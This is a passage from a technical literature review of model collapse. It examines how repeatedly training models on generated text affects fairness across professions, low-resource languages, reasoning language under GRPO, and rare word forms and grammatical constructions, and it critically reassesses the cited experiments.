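*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* tests a similar loop on text. The researchers took 27,752 short biographies of people in 28 professions, with the same number for each profession, and trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on them. This is a small language model with about half a billion parameters. The trained model then wrote new biographies for the next round of training, in one of two ways:

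- In seeded generation, it received the first 30 tokens of a human biography and completed the text, so nearly half of an average biography was still human.
- In few-shot generation, it received three human examples and wrote a whole biography for a given profession.

The researchers combined each method with two ways of training. In the recursive runs, they kept training the latest model on biographies it had written. In the iterative runs, the latest model also wrote the biographies, but the researchers restarted training from the same early model each round, so damage could pass from one round to the next only through the text.

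For the test, the model read real biographies and chose between the person's actual profession and one related alternative, such as physician for a nurse. The researchers compared how often it was right about men and about women in each profession. Their overall measure, the equal-opportunity gap, is

√((1/28) · Σ (TPR_men − TPR_women)²)

where the sum runs over the 28 professions and the rates are in percentage points. Squaring removes the direction of each gap and gives most weight to the largest ones.

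In the recursive seeded run, this gap rose from 13.18 in the model trained on human text to 19.38 after five rounds of training on generated text. Over the same period, perplexity fell from 16.07 to 10.55, which would normally be an improvement. The paper concludes that unfairness sets in before general decline and could serve as an early warning of it.

The perplexity figures do not support this conclusion, because the researchers measured perplexity on each round's own training data. A model's output tends to be text to which it assigns high probability, so a model trained on that output should predict it well even if it has become worse at predicting human-written text. Shumailov and colleagues tested their models on real Wikipedia articles, where perplexity rose, so the two results don't contradict each other. Similarly, in two of the four generator chains of Wyllie and colleagues, those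 for ColoredSVHN and FairFace, the images became easier for the next generator to imitate with each round, even as their quality deteriorated severely.

The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, is a better indicator of decline, and it fell from 42% to 32% in the same run. The table shows the equal-opportunity gap at each round, with the MMLU score in brackets. For comparison, the researchers also trained a model repeatedly on the original human biographies. The table lines up its figures with those of models from the recursive runs that had the same number of rounds of training.

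| Round | Human text only | Recursive, seeded | Recursive, few-shot | Iterative, seeded | Iterative, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 (42.1) | 13.2 (42.1) | 13.2 (42.1) | 13.2 (42.1) | 13.2 (42.1) |
| 1 | 12.6 (40.3) | 15.8 (42.0) | 16.4 (40.6) | 17.5 (42.2) | 16.4 (41.5) |
| 2 | 11.3 (38.2) | 15.4 (39.5) | 18.8 (38.8) | 17.4 (40.3) | 16.4 (40.7) |
| 3 | 12.4 (36.3) | 15.9 (35.5) | 15.6 (29.2) | 14.2 (39.9) | 18.2 (39.8) |
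| 4 | 12.6 (34.6) | 20.4 (33.8) | 13.9 (26.9) | 18.3 (39.3) | 19.7 (39.4) |
| 5 | – | 19.4 (32.1) | 13.5 (24.6) | 17.9 (39.1) | 18.9 (37.3) |

The human-only run strengthens the case that generated text increases the gap, because the gap never rose above its starting point when the model continued training on human biographies. All 20 measurements after training on generated text are higher than every measurement in the human-only run.

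Most of the fall in MMLU had little to do with generated text. After the same amount of training, the model given only human-written biographies scored 34.6% and the one in the recursive seeded run scored 33.8%. Training on nothing but short biographies seems to have reduced the model's general knowledge, whether people or a model wrote them. The decline that supposedly follows unfairness is therefore largely a side effect of training on biographies.

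The first round fits the claim about timing well. In the iterative seeded run, the gap rose by more than 4 points while MMLU did not change. In the recursive seeded run, however, the largest rise came in the fourth round, after MMLU had dropped by more than 6 points.

In the recursive few-shot run, the gap did not work as a steadily growing early warning. It rose to 18.8 and then fell almost to its starting level, as the MMLU score dropped to 25%, the level expected from guessing. Judging by the last round alone, fairness had hardly changed. But the model had also become worse at recognising professions, with accuracy down from 80% to 72%. Between the second round and the fifth, the gap for attorneys shrank from 44 points to almost nothing, while the gap for nurses stayed at around 29. A failing model can look fairer because it has stopped making distinctions, like the classifier that approves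 everyone.

### Which professions changed

In the recursive seeded run, attorneys and nurses account for about two thirds of the rise in unfairness, measured as the sum of squared gaps, and the changes in both professions follow familiar stereotypes. The model recognised male attorneys more accurately than female attorneys, and this gap grew from 21 to 49 points. Its only other option was paralegal, so it was increasingly misclassifying female attorneys as paralegals. For nurses, the gap favoured women and grew from 9 to 43 points, with the model misclassifying men as physicians.

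The gaps in other professions changed differently. The gap for pastors was the largest at the start, at 44 points, and barely changed. Women are only about 10% of the rappers in the test data, yet the gap for rappers narrowed from 15 to 5 points. Men are about 7% of the dietitians, and their disadvantage at the end was only 4 points. So the rarest groups did not generally lose the most, although a choice between two professions is a crude test and some pairs are easier to tell apart than others.

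These figures are also noisy. The two seeded runs seem to have followed the same procedure in their first generated round, since both started from the model trained on human text, yet their overall gaps were 15.8 and 17.5, and their gaps for nurses were 7 and 27. Differences of a point or two in the table probably mean little, and a large change in one profession could be partly due to chance. The rise across all four runs is more convincing than the trend in any one run.

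The paper's other bias tests gave mixed results. The SoFA score, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to stereotypes about different gender identities, doubled from 0.51 to 1.02 in the recursive seeded run. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a nearly identical alternative. That rate rose from 57.8% to 61.3% in the first round but ended at 55.6%, slightly below where it began.

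### When bias stays bounded

A loop doesn't have to run away. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, looked for a condition under which bias stops growing. In their setting, developers keep all earlier data and add *m* examples with human labels and *k* examples with model labels in every round, then retrain the model from scratch. A training method is "consistently calibrated" if the bias in the model's predictions differs from the bias in its training data by no more than a small amount, δ. It must do this however the examples are labelled. If δ also doesn't grow as the data accumulate, the bias of every later model stays within

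((m + k) / m) · δ

of the bias in the original human data.

The reasoning is easiest to follow in the long run, when nearly all the data come from later rounds. Let *d* be the extra bias in the training data. Human labels add none, while the model's labels carry the data's extra bias plus at most another δ. The average over both kinds is

d = (k / (m + k)) · (d + δ)

which gives d = (k/m) · δ. The next model adds up to δ of its own, and the total is the bound above. If half of the new labels are human, bias can grow to at most twice δ. If a fifth are human, the limit is five times δ, and if none are, there is no limit at all. The fully synthetic classifier chains of Wyllie and colleagues belong to this last case, so a slide that continues for 40 generations is compatible with the theorem.

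Whether δ is small depends on how the model handles uncertainty. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photographs of women in hospitals, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, with nothing in the picture to tell them apart. The most accurate classifier labels them all as nurses, so the next dataset has no women labeled as doctors. A calibrated classifier, which picks "nurse" at random two thirds of the time and "doctor" otherwise, preserves each group's share of the data. However, it labels only 56% of the women correctly instead of 67%, and many of the women it labels as doctors are nurses.

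Their experiments mostly matched the theory's predictions. In the first, half of the images showed dogs and the rest showed nine other kinds of object. After 90 rounds, the share of images that the classifier labeled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points when 80% of new labels came from the model, and by 0.3 points when half did. Overall accuracy improved because the dataset had grown tenfold.

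The second used imSitu, a collection of photographs of people doing things such as cooking. In activities where women were a clear majority, they made up about 70% of the people in the data, but the first model labelled 90% of the people as female. After 16 rounds of feedback, the figure was 97% when most of the labels came from models and 95% when half did. With a δ of 20 points, the theorem's upper limit is 100%, so it gives no protection here. In activities with a male majority, the share labelled female fell to below 10%.

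Of all these experiments, the one on imSitu most clearly supports the idea that a group loses representation because it is a minority. Both men and women lost representation in activities where they were outnumbered. However, most of the shift in the female-majority activities happened before any feedback, when women's share rose from 70% to 90%. Sixteen rounds of retraining added only another 5 to 7 points, partly because the share was already close to 100%.

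In the third experiment, GPT-2 completed sentences from the web, and Taori and Hashimoto tracked toxic language and the number of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive text. When the model drew its words at random from the likely options, the average number of quotation marks per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. With beam search, the method Shumailov and colleagues used in their Wikipedia experiment, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, more than the theoretical limit. Toxicity under beam search fell from 14.5% to 11.5%, because this model was already less toxic than its data and retraining amplified that difference too.

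Deliberately overtraining the model made beam search much more stable, with 0.8 quotation marks at the end. But its perplexity on new text rose from 32 to 599, so overtraining is more useful as a test of the theory than as a remedy.

The theorem assumes that the inputs, such as photographs or the beginnings of sentences, stay the same while models supply only the labels or continuations. It therefore applies to the classifier chains of Wyllie and colleagues but not to their generator chains, in which the images changed. It also does not cover cases in which a dialect disappears from the inputs.

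### Image classifiers that did not get less fair

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*, expected generated images to amplify bias but mostly did not find this. Their loop was milder than the one in the CelebA experiment. They mixed the original images with at most the last three batches of generated ones, and filtered out low-quality generated images. In each generation, they trained a new generator and several types of classifier on the mixture.

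On coloured digits, most classifiers became more accurate over 10 generations, and the usual fairness measures improved slightly or stayed steady, even when the colours were unevenly distributed at the start. Accuracy for the worst-served subgroups varied much more. With evenly distributed colours, it improved for the two largest classifiers and declined for the smaller ones. With uneven colours, it fell markedly for VGG-19, one of the two largest, and rose for AlexNet, which had declined with even colours. Testing only one classifier could therefore easily have given a misleading result.

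On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, the classifiers learned 20 broad categories, each containing five hidden subgroups. Accuracy generally declined, by up to 20% for the smallest classifier, but the gaps between subgroups narrowed on two of the three fairness measures. This may be because subgroups with high accuracy had further to fall, rather than because the others improved. Classifiers that had already been trained on another large image collection deteriorated faster, and more of them became less fair.

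The generator is part of the explanation. The researchers scored it with the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when generated images are more like real ones. On CIFAR-100 the score stayed above 200 throughout, which suggests that the images were poor. On Hard ImageNet, where they fine-tuned the much better Stable Diffusion model, the score began at 58 but rose to 186 in the third generation. The background in that dataset often reveals the correct label. Classifiers relied on it less over the generations, even as accuracy tended to fall, which can happen when bad images make the background a less reliable shortcut.

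Most of the groups in this study were colours, kinds of object or backgrounds. One of CIFAR-100's 20 broad categories is people, divided into babies, boys, girls, men and women, but the researchers reported only averages across all 20. The study is a useful check on the claim that generated data always amplifies bias, but it gives little idea of how large the effect on a particular community would be.

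### What small models can show

Small models are useful mainly because researchers can rerun them under different conditions. The human-only run with Qwen is the best example, since without it the fall in MMLU scores would look like damage from generated text. Even small models can take a long time to retrain repeatedly. Wyllie and colleagues spent about a week doing so on CelebA and FairFace, and they stopped early.

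The size of the effect would probably be different in large commercial models, but it could be larger or smaller. A larger model can usually reproduce its training data more faithfully, which should make δ smaller. But developers also tune their models to give preferred answers, and users often choose settings that favour likely ones, which could make δ larger. The most severe results came from chains in which each model was trained only on its predecessor's output, whereas a commercial developer would normally keep a large stock of human text.

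The groups also have far more in common than two languages do. Biographies of men and women share nearly all of their vocabulary and grammar, so a model that loses some details about one group can still write about it using what it learned from the other. Greenlandic shares much less with English, so if its rare words disappear from the training data, a model can't relearn them from English text.

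## Do low-resource languages degrade faster than English?

Nobody seems to have tested this directly. A direct test would retrain models on their own output for several generations, in languages with very different amounts of human text, and measure how much the models degrade in each language. The closest evidence is one preliminary measurement with GPT-2, some experiments in which models learn from their own answers to maths problems, and a few studies that stop after a single round of generated text. The results are mixed, and the most striking ones come from a different kind of training loop than the one a direct test would use.

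### Sentences scored by GPT-2

Jarvis and colleagues used GPT-2 to calculate the perplexity of thousands of sentences in several languages that use the Latin alphabet. English and French sentences had lower perplexity than Indonesian and Albanian ones. When the researchers added generated text in each language, all the distributions shifted towards lower perplexity and began to overlap. Swedish and Polish moved furthest. Jarvis and colleagues take this as a sign that collapse makes languages more alike and that models forget low-resource languages first.

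However, the paper does not describe retraining GPT-2, so the same fixed model apparently scored both sets of sentences. If so, the lower perplexity shows only that the collection became more predictable to GPT-2, not that any model became worse at Swedish. When Shumailov and colleagues retrained a model, the damage appeared as higher perplexity on human text.

A shift like this could appear even if models had not become worse at any language, because a model's own output is often easy for it to predict. In *ForTIFAI* (2025), a fine-tuned Llama model predicted text it had generated with clearly higher confidence than unseen text, while the original model was equally confident on both. As a hypothetical example, suppose GPT-2's own sentences have an average log-perplexity of 3 in any language, human English sentences 4, and human Albanian sentences 6. If generated sentences replace a third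 of the human ones, the English average falls from 4 to 3.67, while the Albanian average falls three times as far, from 6 to 5.

The ranking of languages is also doubtful. OpenAI trained GPT-2 mainly on English, so a language can be unfamiliar to GPT-2 and have high perplexity even if it has plenty of digital text. Swedish and Polish have far more digital text than Albanian, so if scarcity caused the shift, Albanian should have shifted more than they did. Perplexity per token is hard to compare across languages because GPT-2 splits words in other languages into more pieces than English words.

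The size of the experiment is unclear because the figure's caption gives 15,000 original and 5,000 generated sentences per language, while the main text gives 16,000 and 2,000. The experiment illustrates Jarvis and colleagues' hypothesis but doesn't test it. They call the result preliminary and say they present it only to support their position.

### How soon generated text might take over

Their other argument is about timing: if generated text follows population while human text follows resources, poorer languages will reach a high generated share sooner. If a language has *N* speakers who each add *g* words of generated text to *H* words of human text, the generated share is

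Ng / (Ng + H)

Suppose one language has 100 million speakers and 100 billion words of human text, and another has 10 million speakers and 1 billion words. If every speaker uses a model to generate 100 words, model-generated text makes up 9% of all text in the first language and 50% in the second, even though the second has only a tenth as much generated text.

This formula depends on the amount of human text per speaker, not the size of the language. Taken literally, the argument implies that Icelandic, whose few speakers write a great deal, is safer than Bengali, which has many speakers but comparatively little digital text.

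The argument also assumes that *g* is similar everywhere, which is doubtful because access to models is unequal. It further requires speakers to publish generated text where developers collect training data, and developers to leave it in. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that people might generate a lot of text because communities that avoid these tools could fall behind economically, but they do not measure *g* for any language.

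The argument is more convincing as a reply to optimists. According to Jarvis and colleagues, Schaeffer and colleagues suggested that humanity might train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse. Jarvis and colleagues reply that this estimate assumes abundant human data, which many languages lack. That seems right, but it only removes a reason not to worry and doesn't show that models are already getting worse in small languages. Jarvis and colleagues also concede that unequal resources could explain a widening gap between languages, with model collapse contributing little.

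### Reasoning that switches to English

Developers often improve a model's reasoning by giving it problems whose answers a program can check. A common method is Group-Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and the program gives each answer a reward *r*, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each answer's "advantage" is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

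Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Training then makes the words in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model answers a question in Ukrainian eight times. Three of the four answers that reason in English are right, compared with one of the four that reason in Ukrainian. The rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so each right answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1. The advantages sum to +2 for the English answers and −2 for the Ukrainian ones. Training therefore favours reasoning in English, even though the reward doesn't depend on language.

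*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) introduced the term "cross-lingual collapse" for this drift. The researchers trained three small models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, after translating it into five languages with GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of words in the models' reasoning, excluding mathematical notation, that were in the language of the question before and after training.

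| Language of the questions | OLMo2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 75.8 → 0.3 | 95.5 → 94.1 | 92.3 → 92.9 |
| Japanese | 86.2 → 2.3 | 97.0 → 96.4 | 96.5 → 95.8 |
| Korean | 93.7 → 14.3 | 90.5 → 82.4 | 96.7 → 94.3 |
| Thai | 81.7 → 1.4 | 94.2 → 84.1 | 87.2 → 8.3 |
| Ukrainian | 75.8 → 0.3 | 82.9 → 0.3 | 98.8 → 99.3 |

The paper concludes that the drift is negligible in high-resource Chinese and Japanese, moderate in Korean and severe in lower-resource Thai and Ukrainian. The averages for Llama and Qwen fit this description, but Llama switched to English when working in Ukrainian and mostly stayed in Thai, while Qwen did the opposite. OLMo2, whose training data was mostly English, switched in all five languages. The choice of model seems to have mattered at least as much as the language. Thai and Ukrainian have tens of millions of speakers and plenty of digital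 text, so results for them are weak evidence about a language like Greenlandic.

Harder problems can cause the same switch in a better-resourced language. After 2,000 training steps on GSM8K alone, Qwen's reasoning on Korean questions was still 94% Korean. When the researchers added more difficult problems, the Korean share fell to 14.5%, while accuracy on the harder MATH500 test rose from 27% to 47%.

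Models can also stop answering in languages with abundant text. Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond English-Centric Training*, used GRPO to train a Qwen model on maths problems in Chinese or German. Before this training, the model answered Chinese questions in Chinese 91% of the time and German questions in German 95% of the time. Training on problems in either language reduced that language's figure to 0%. Training on English problems barely changed either figure.

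The most likely explanation is that the drift depends on how much better a model does in English on the problems it is given. That advantage is often larger when the other language has little text. Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, trained nine models in 11 languages and rewarded reasoning either in English or in the language of the question. Average scores were 1.3 to 4.1 points higher when English was rewarded, depending on the model. The advantage was much larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than in French, Chinese, Japanese or German.

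The study shows that developers can control the drift. When training used one language at a time and rewarded models for using the question's language, the models reasoned in that language in 95% of their answers to test questions in it. Because every run rewarded a particular language, the study does not show whether models would have drifted without such a reward.

### Better answers, less Ukrainian

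Accuracy usually improved, so "degrade" does not describe some of these results well. Llama's score on Ukrainian questions rose from 54% to 71% as Ukrainian disappeared from its reasoning. In the study by Huang and colleagues, training on German problems raised the model's accuracy in Bengali from 1% to 63%. These changes would count as improvements on a benchmark that checks only final answers, but a Ukrainian pupil who wants to follow the model's reasoning would be worse off.

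Llama gained less accuracy when it kept reasoning in Ukrainian. A bonus in proportion to the share of Ukrainian words kept its reasoning 82% Ukrainian, but accuracy rose to only 62.5%, about half the original gain. Adding Korean problems to the training did not help. Adding Korean, Chinese and English problems restored most of the Ukrainian, again with lower accuracy.

GRPO can also reduce accuracy, though not always in the weaker language. Dobler and colleagues found that some Qwen3 models trained only on Swahili or Telugu became much worse at tasks containing English text but kept their performance in the training language. Training without English problems also lowered several models' accuracy on difficult maths in many languages. The team ran each setting only once, so some of these failures may be due to chance.

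In both GRPO and model collapse, a model learns from its own output and one kind of text can disappear, but for different reasons. Model collapse can remove a rare word because, by chance, the word is missing from the text collected for the next round of training. Ukrainian reasoning disappears under GRPO because it earns less reward. GRPO also gives the model information it did not have, through the program that checks its answers.

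In ordinary text generation, lowering the temperature favours common continuations and should speed up the loss of rare ones. In the Ukrainian GRPO experiment, however, lowering it from 1.0 to 0.8 kept the reasoning 81% Ukrainian, compared with 0.3% at 1.0, probably because the model produced fewer English answers at the start, so training had fewer of them to reward.

GRPO also does not change the existing Ukrainian text. It could contribute to model collapse if a developer trained later models on the resulting answers, because most of those answers would be in English, but the experiments did not test this.

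### Other multilingual experiments

Training a model on its own output sometimes helps its weaker languages more than its stronger ones. In *Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-improving*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2024) had a Llama model answer the same questions in several languages and translate its English answers into the others. They then trained it to prefer the translations to the answers it had originally written in those languages.

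GPT-4 Turbo compared the model's answers before and after one round of training. The new model's wins exceeded its losses by 15 percentage points in English and 62 in Russian. Russian had more room to improve because the original model often answered Russian questions in the wrong language. German also gained more than Spanish or French. All these languages improved again in a second round, by more similar amounts. None of the languages tested is low-resource.

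*Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does include small languages. A model translated English sentences into another language and back, and was trained with GRPO using a reward for resemblance to the original English. Translation improved in languages such as Friulian, Wolof and Central Aymara. As in the maths experiments, the reward came from comparing the output with something outside the loop, here the original sentence.

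Without such a check, a low-resource language may do worse even in the first round. *A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) compared classifiers trained on generated examples with classifiers trained on human ones. With the best generation method, performance was 3.1% lower in German, 5.8% lower in English and 11.5% lower in Welsh. This is probably the closest result to the expected pattern, although English did worse than German. The comparison measures how well models write training examples in each language, and the resulting classifiers were not used to generate more data.

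*BhashaKritika* (2025) found no such harm in Indian languages. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter model on 15 billion tokens of web text, then continued training with either more passes over the same text or newly generated text. The generated text gave similar or slightly better results, such as 0.499 against 0.491 on a sentiment test. On MILU, a test of general knowledge, both models scored about 0.24, close to chance with four options, so that test could hardly have detected a loss. The study also compared generated text with repeated human text, a weaker baseline than new human text.

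### Word structure, tokenisers and code-switching

Two languages with the same amount of text might still degrade at different rates. In agglutinative languages such as Turkish and Swahili, which build long words from many parts, the rate may depend partly on the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens.

Tokenisers usually give frequent strings of letters their own token, so a common English word may be a single token while a long Swahili word takes five. If a model has a 98% chance of getting each token right, it writes the English word correctly 98% of the time and the Swahili word about 90% of the time. A model retrained on this text could learn the extra mistakes. However, if a word disappears from the training data, a model that can still produce its tokens can put them together to form the word again.

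This protection works best when the pieces match the meaningful parts of words, which they may often fail to do. *What Tokens are Learned when Tokenization is Optimized Jointly with Language Modeling?* (2026) examined an experimental system that learns to split words as it learns to predict text. Its pieces matched the meaningful parts less well and less consistently in agglutinative languages. It split one Tamil word correctly early in training but later settled on a wrong split.

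The tokeniser also affects how well a model learns a language. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compared tokenisers that divided their vocabulary differently among 31 languages. One division made predictions of Tamil text worse by 0.267 bits per byte, a measure that doesn't depend on how the tokeniser splits words. Adjusting the mixture of languages to compensate still left a penalty of 0.181. A poor tokeniser could therefore make the generation 0 model worse at a language, which would give generation 1 worse text to train on.

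Repeated self-training can shrink the vocabulary of word pieces a model uses without lowering its usual scores. In *Self-Vocabularizing Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2025), ten rounds of self-training on German–English translation reduced the vocabulary from 10,000 pieces to 8,702, while BLEU, a standard translation score, rose from 34.6 to 36.1. The smaller vocabulary may be harmless or even useful for German and English, but nobody knows whether the same is true for a small language whose rare pieces carry grammatical information.

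Code-switching, in which speakers mix words from two languages, makes the outcome even harder to predict. Jarvis and colleagues describe two possibilities. Borrowed words may become common enough to make a language's own words rare, and models then stop producing them. Or the borrowed words may stay rare and disappear, so that generated text looks purer than the language people speak.

Shared alphabets and mixed-language text make it harder to measure a model's shift toward English. The study of cross-lingual collapse identified languages by their script, which works for telling English from Korean or Ukrainian but not from Swahili, which also uses the Latin alphabet. Some of the models in the study also wrote Korean reasoning under English headings such as "Annual Revenue", and a word count alone cannot show whether this is ordinary mixing or the start of a switch to English.

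### The missing experiment

A useful experiment would separate the effect of the amount of text from that of other differences between languages. Researchers could train small models from scratch on English, Turkish, Swahili and Welsh, first with realistic amounts of text and then with equal amounts, cutting each collection to the size of the smallest. If the reduced English deteriorates as fast as Welsh, quantity is the likely cause. If Turkish and Swahili still deteriorate faster than English on equal amounts of text, word structure or the tokeniser becomes a better explanation. Starting from an existing model would spoil the comparison, because it would already have learned far more English.

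The experiment should also vary the share of generated text on its own. Giving every language the same share would show whether some are more sensitive to it. Giving each language the share predicted by Jarvis and colleagues would show how much the timing they describe adds. The researchers would need to test both replacing the human text and adding to it, since keeping the human text could change the result.

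Each chain of models trained on generated text needs a matching chain that continues training on human text. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) used this kind of control for two models. After five generations, perplexity on unseen human text was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia-160M and 1.46 times for the larger Gemma-2-2B. Repeating this comparison in each language, measured in bits per byte, would answer much of the question.

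Small languages may have so little text that a model must train on the same documents many times. In the study of 31 languages, repeating documents did the most harm in Bengali and Tamil. Comparing generated text with repeated human text could therefore make generated text look safer than it is, so at least one control should use new human text.

Comparing how quickly languages degrade may be difficult because it is hard to find enough text in languages such as Welsh or Swahili that people certainly wrote. Computing power is not the main obstacle, since Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, ran ten generations with models of 7 billion parameters. They compared verb forms in English, German and Turkish, but not how quickly each language as a whole deteriorated.

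## Which dialect features and rare word forms disappear first?

The forms most at risk seem to be rare ones that a more common form or pattern can replace. A model can stop using some of a language's words and constructions and still write it fluently. Most of the evidence comes from standard varieties, because no published study appears to have followed a dialect's features through several generations of models.

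### Président and présidente

The clearest counts come from machine translation. Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam (2021), in *Machine Translationese*, trained three kinds of system to translate European Parliament proceedings between English and French and between English and Spanish. One was an older phrase-based system, and the other two were neural networks, an LSTM and a Transformer (the design behind most of today's language models). Each system was trained on about 1.5 million pairs of sentences and then translated the source sentences from those same pairs. This was a very easy test, since the training data included a human translation of every sentence.

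The output was less varied than the human text on all nine of the team's measures. The table shows how often each French form of "president" appeared.

| Form | Human text | Phrase-based | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *président* (masculine singular) | 93,774 | 99,367 | 95,272 | 92,946 |
| *présidents* (masculine plural) | 2,029 | 2,019 | 2,039 | 1,952 |
| *présidente* (feminine singular) | 1,490 | 496 | 291 | 617 |
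| *présidentes* (feminine plural) | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Rarity alone doesn't explain these figures. *Présidents* was only about a third more common than *présidente* in the human text, yet its count hardly changed, while the count for *présidente* fell by 59% to 80%. This is probably because the English noun marks number but not gender. "Presidents" has to be translated as a French plural, but "president" could be either gender, and the masculine is the safer guess.

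Chance doesn't explain the loss of *présidentes* either. If the systems had picked forms at random at their original rates, the word would have been missing from the output only about once in 3,000 attempts. But translation systems normally search for the most probable translation, so a form that is seldom the most probable can disappear at once, which is an extreme case of sharpening.

Vanmassenhove later cited the loss of *présidentes* in a passage about iterative training, but the form disappeared without the team ever retraining a system on its own translations. The experiment shows how quickly a rare form can disappear, but not what further rounds of training would do to *présidente*.

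Vanmassenhove and colleagues also concluded that the systems harmed French and Spanish, which have many word forms, more than English, but their figures are less clear. One measure, the average length of text before its vocabulary becomes too repetitive, fell more in English (13% for the phrase-based system and 20% for the LSTM) than in French (6% and 12%).

### Rare constructions and irregular verbs

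Researchers who study language evolution had already run similar chains with people. In an iterated learning experiment, one person learns a made-up language from examples, then tries to use it, and the next person learns from those attempts. Learners can't remember everything, so they guess the rest, and their guesses tend to follow the easiest pattern. In theory, if every learner starts with the same expectations and updates them by the rules of probability, the language eventually reflects those expectations rather than the original language.

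A language that only has to be easy to learn becomes simple but can't express much. When learners also have to communicate with it, they tend to develop a regular system that can still express many meanings.

Guo and colleagues tested whether language models change a language in the same way. They started with 50,000 passages from the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text. In each of ten generations, the latest model wrote 50,000 continuations of short prompts, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on them, as in the iterative runs with biographies. They did this with LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, running each condition five times.

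The number of different words in the text fell from 28,412 to 14,209 with LLaMA-2 and to 15,347 with Mistral. The researchers also tracked 50 sentence constructions in English. By generation 10, the rarest quarter had kept 32% of their original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. This table shows, for some of the constructions, the last generation in which each kept more than half of its original diversity.

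| Construction | Invented example | Last generation above half |
|---|---|---|
| Simple transitive | Maria opened the door. | 10 |
| Passive | The door was opened. | 9 |
| Cleft | It was Maria who opened the door. | 4 |
| Left-dislocation | Maria, she opened the door. | 4 |
| Rhetorical question | Who doesn't like an open door? | 3 |
| Comparative correlative | The harder you push, the less it moves. | 3 |
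| Quotative inversion | "Come in," said Maria. | 2 |

More frequent constructions tended to last longer, with a correlation of 0.73 between how long a construction lasted and the logarithm of its frequency. Guo and colleagues also point out that many of the constructions lost early depend on context, such as what the speaker wants to emphasise. These constructions tend to be rare, so it is hard to tell whether rarity or dependence on context made them vulnerable.

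Regular verbs replaced irregular ones. The next table shows the percentage of regular forms among the verbs tested. In English and German, irregular verbs are those like "wring", whose past tense doesn't follow the usual pattern. In Turkish, the test was whether suffixes followed the regular rules, including vowel harmony, which matches a suffix's vowels to those of the word. The percentages therefore can't be compared between languages, but they all changed in the same direction.

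| Language | Original text | Generation 3 | Generation 5 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 62 | 69 | 75 | 87 |
| German | 48 | 53 | 58 | 70 |
| Turkish | 71 | 77 | 82 | 91 |

Rare irregular forms disappeared first. "Wrung" had become "wringed" by generation 3, while the very common "went" lasted until generation 10, when the models also produced sentences such as "He goed to the store". A model that has seen few examples of "wrung" has little evidence that "wring" is an exception to the "-ed" pattern that thousands of verbs follow. Sharpening the output distribution with a lower temperature speeds this up. At generation 10, 92% of the English forms were regular at a temperature of 0.5, compared with 81% at 1.0.

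The shrinking vocabulary that Guo and colleagues found is better evidence that rare words were disappearing than the change they found in word frequencies. In most texts, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1/*r*^α, where *r* is its rank from most common to rarest. Guo and colleagues found that α fell from 1.07 to 0.82 and took this as a sign that the distribution had narrowed. But a lower α means that frequency falls more slowly with rank. At 1.07, the top word is about 1,600 times as common as the thousandth, and at 0.82 only about 290 times.

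### The rise and fall of compositionality

Guo and colleagues' most distinctive result concerns compositionality, the regular way in which the parts of a sentence combine to give its meaning. They measured how much pairs of sentences differed in meaning and in structure, then calculated the correlation between the two. A high correlation means that sentences with similar meanings tend to have similar structures. For example, "Rosa sent a card to Ali" and "The nurse sent a form to the clinic" have identical structures and similar meanings, since in both somebody sends something to a recipient.

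With LLaMA-2, the correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by generation 3 and then fell to 0.31 by generation 10. Accuracy on COGS, which tests whether a model can produce the logical form of unfamiliar sentences, followed the same pattern, rising from 34% to 39% and then falling to 21%. The explanation from iterated learning is that successive generations first lose exceptions, which makes the language more systematic, and then lose distinctions that the language needs.

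An ordinary account of model collapse predicts only decline, so the researchers treat the early rise as their strongest evidence for iterated learning. The rise might also have come from the removal of random noise in the original text. To rule this out, they repeated the experiment with artificial text whose grammar was completely regular. The correlation rose from 0.52 to 0.54, then fell to 0.33. The fall is convincing, but a rise of 0.02 is weak evidence that noise removal didn't cause the original rise.

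Filtering the passages prevented the fall in compositionality. In one condition, a larger model scored each passage on whether it could support correct answers to questions, was consistent and could be summarised accurately, and the researchers kept the top-scoring 70%. Compositionality was still 0.48 at generation 10, but it fell to 0.33 when they discarded 30% of the passages at random. The filter also preserved more words, 22,847 compared with 14,209.

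Irregular verbs got only partial protection. The share of regular English forms still rose from 62% to 71%, perhaps because "She wringed the cloth" is as easy to understand as "She wrung the cloth". The same problem would affect dialects, since a standard form usually conveys the same facts as the dialect form it replaces.

### More connectives, fewer questions

Liu (2026) argues in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It* that frequency is not the main factor in what disappears. Liu trained five small English models, from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to Pythia-2.8B, on their own output. In each generation, the latest version of each model wrote 3,000 texts and was then trained further on them. Liu tracked 17 features and gave each a "structural depth", the number of nested grammatical relations a sentence needs to contain it. Words such as "however" have a depth of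 0, regular past tenses 1, passives and questions 2, and subjunctives 3.

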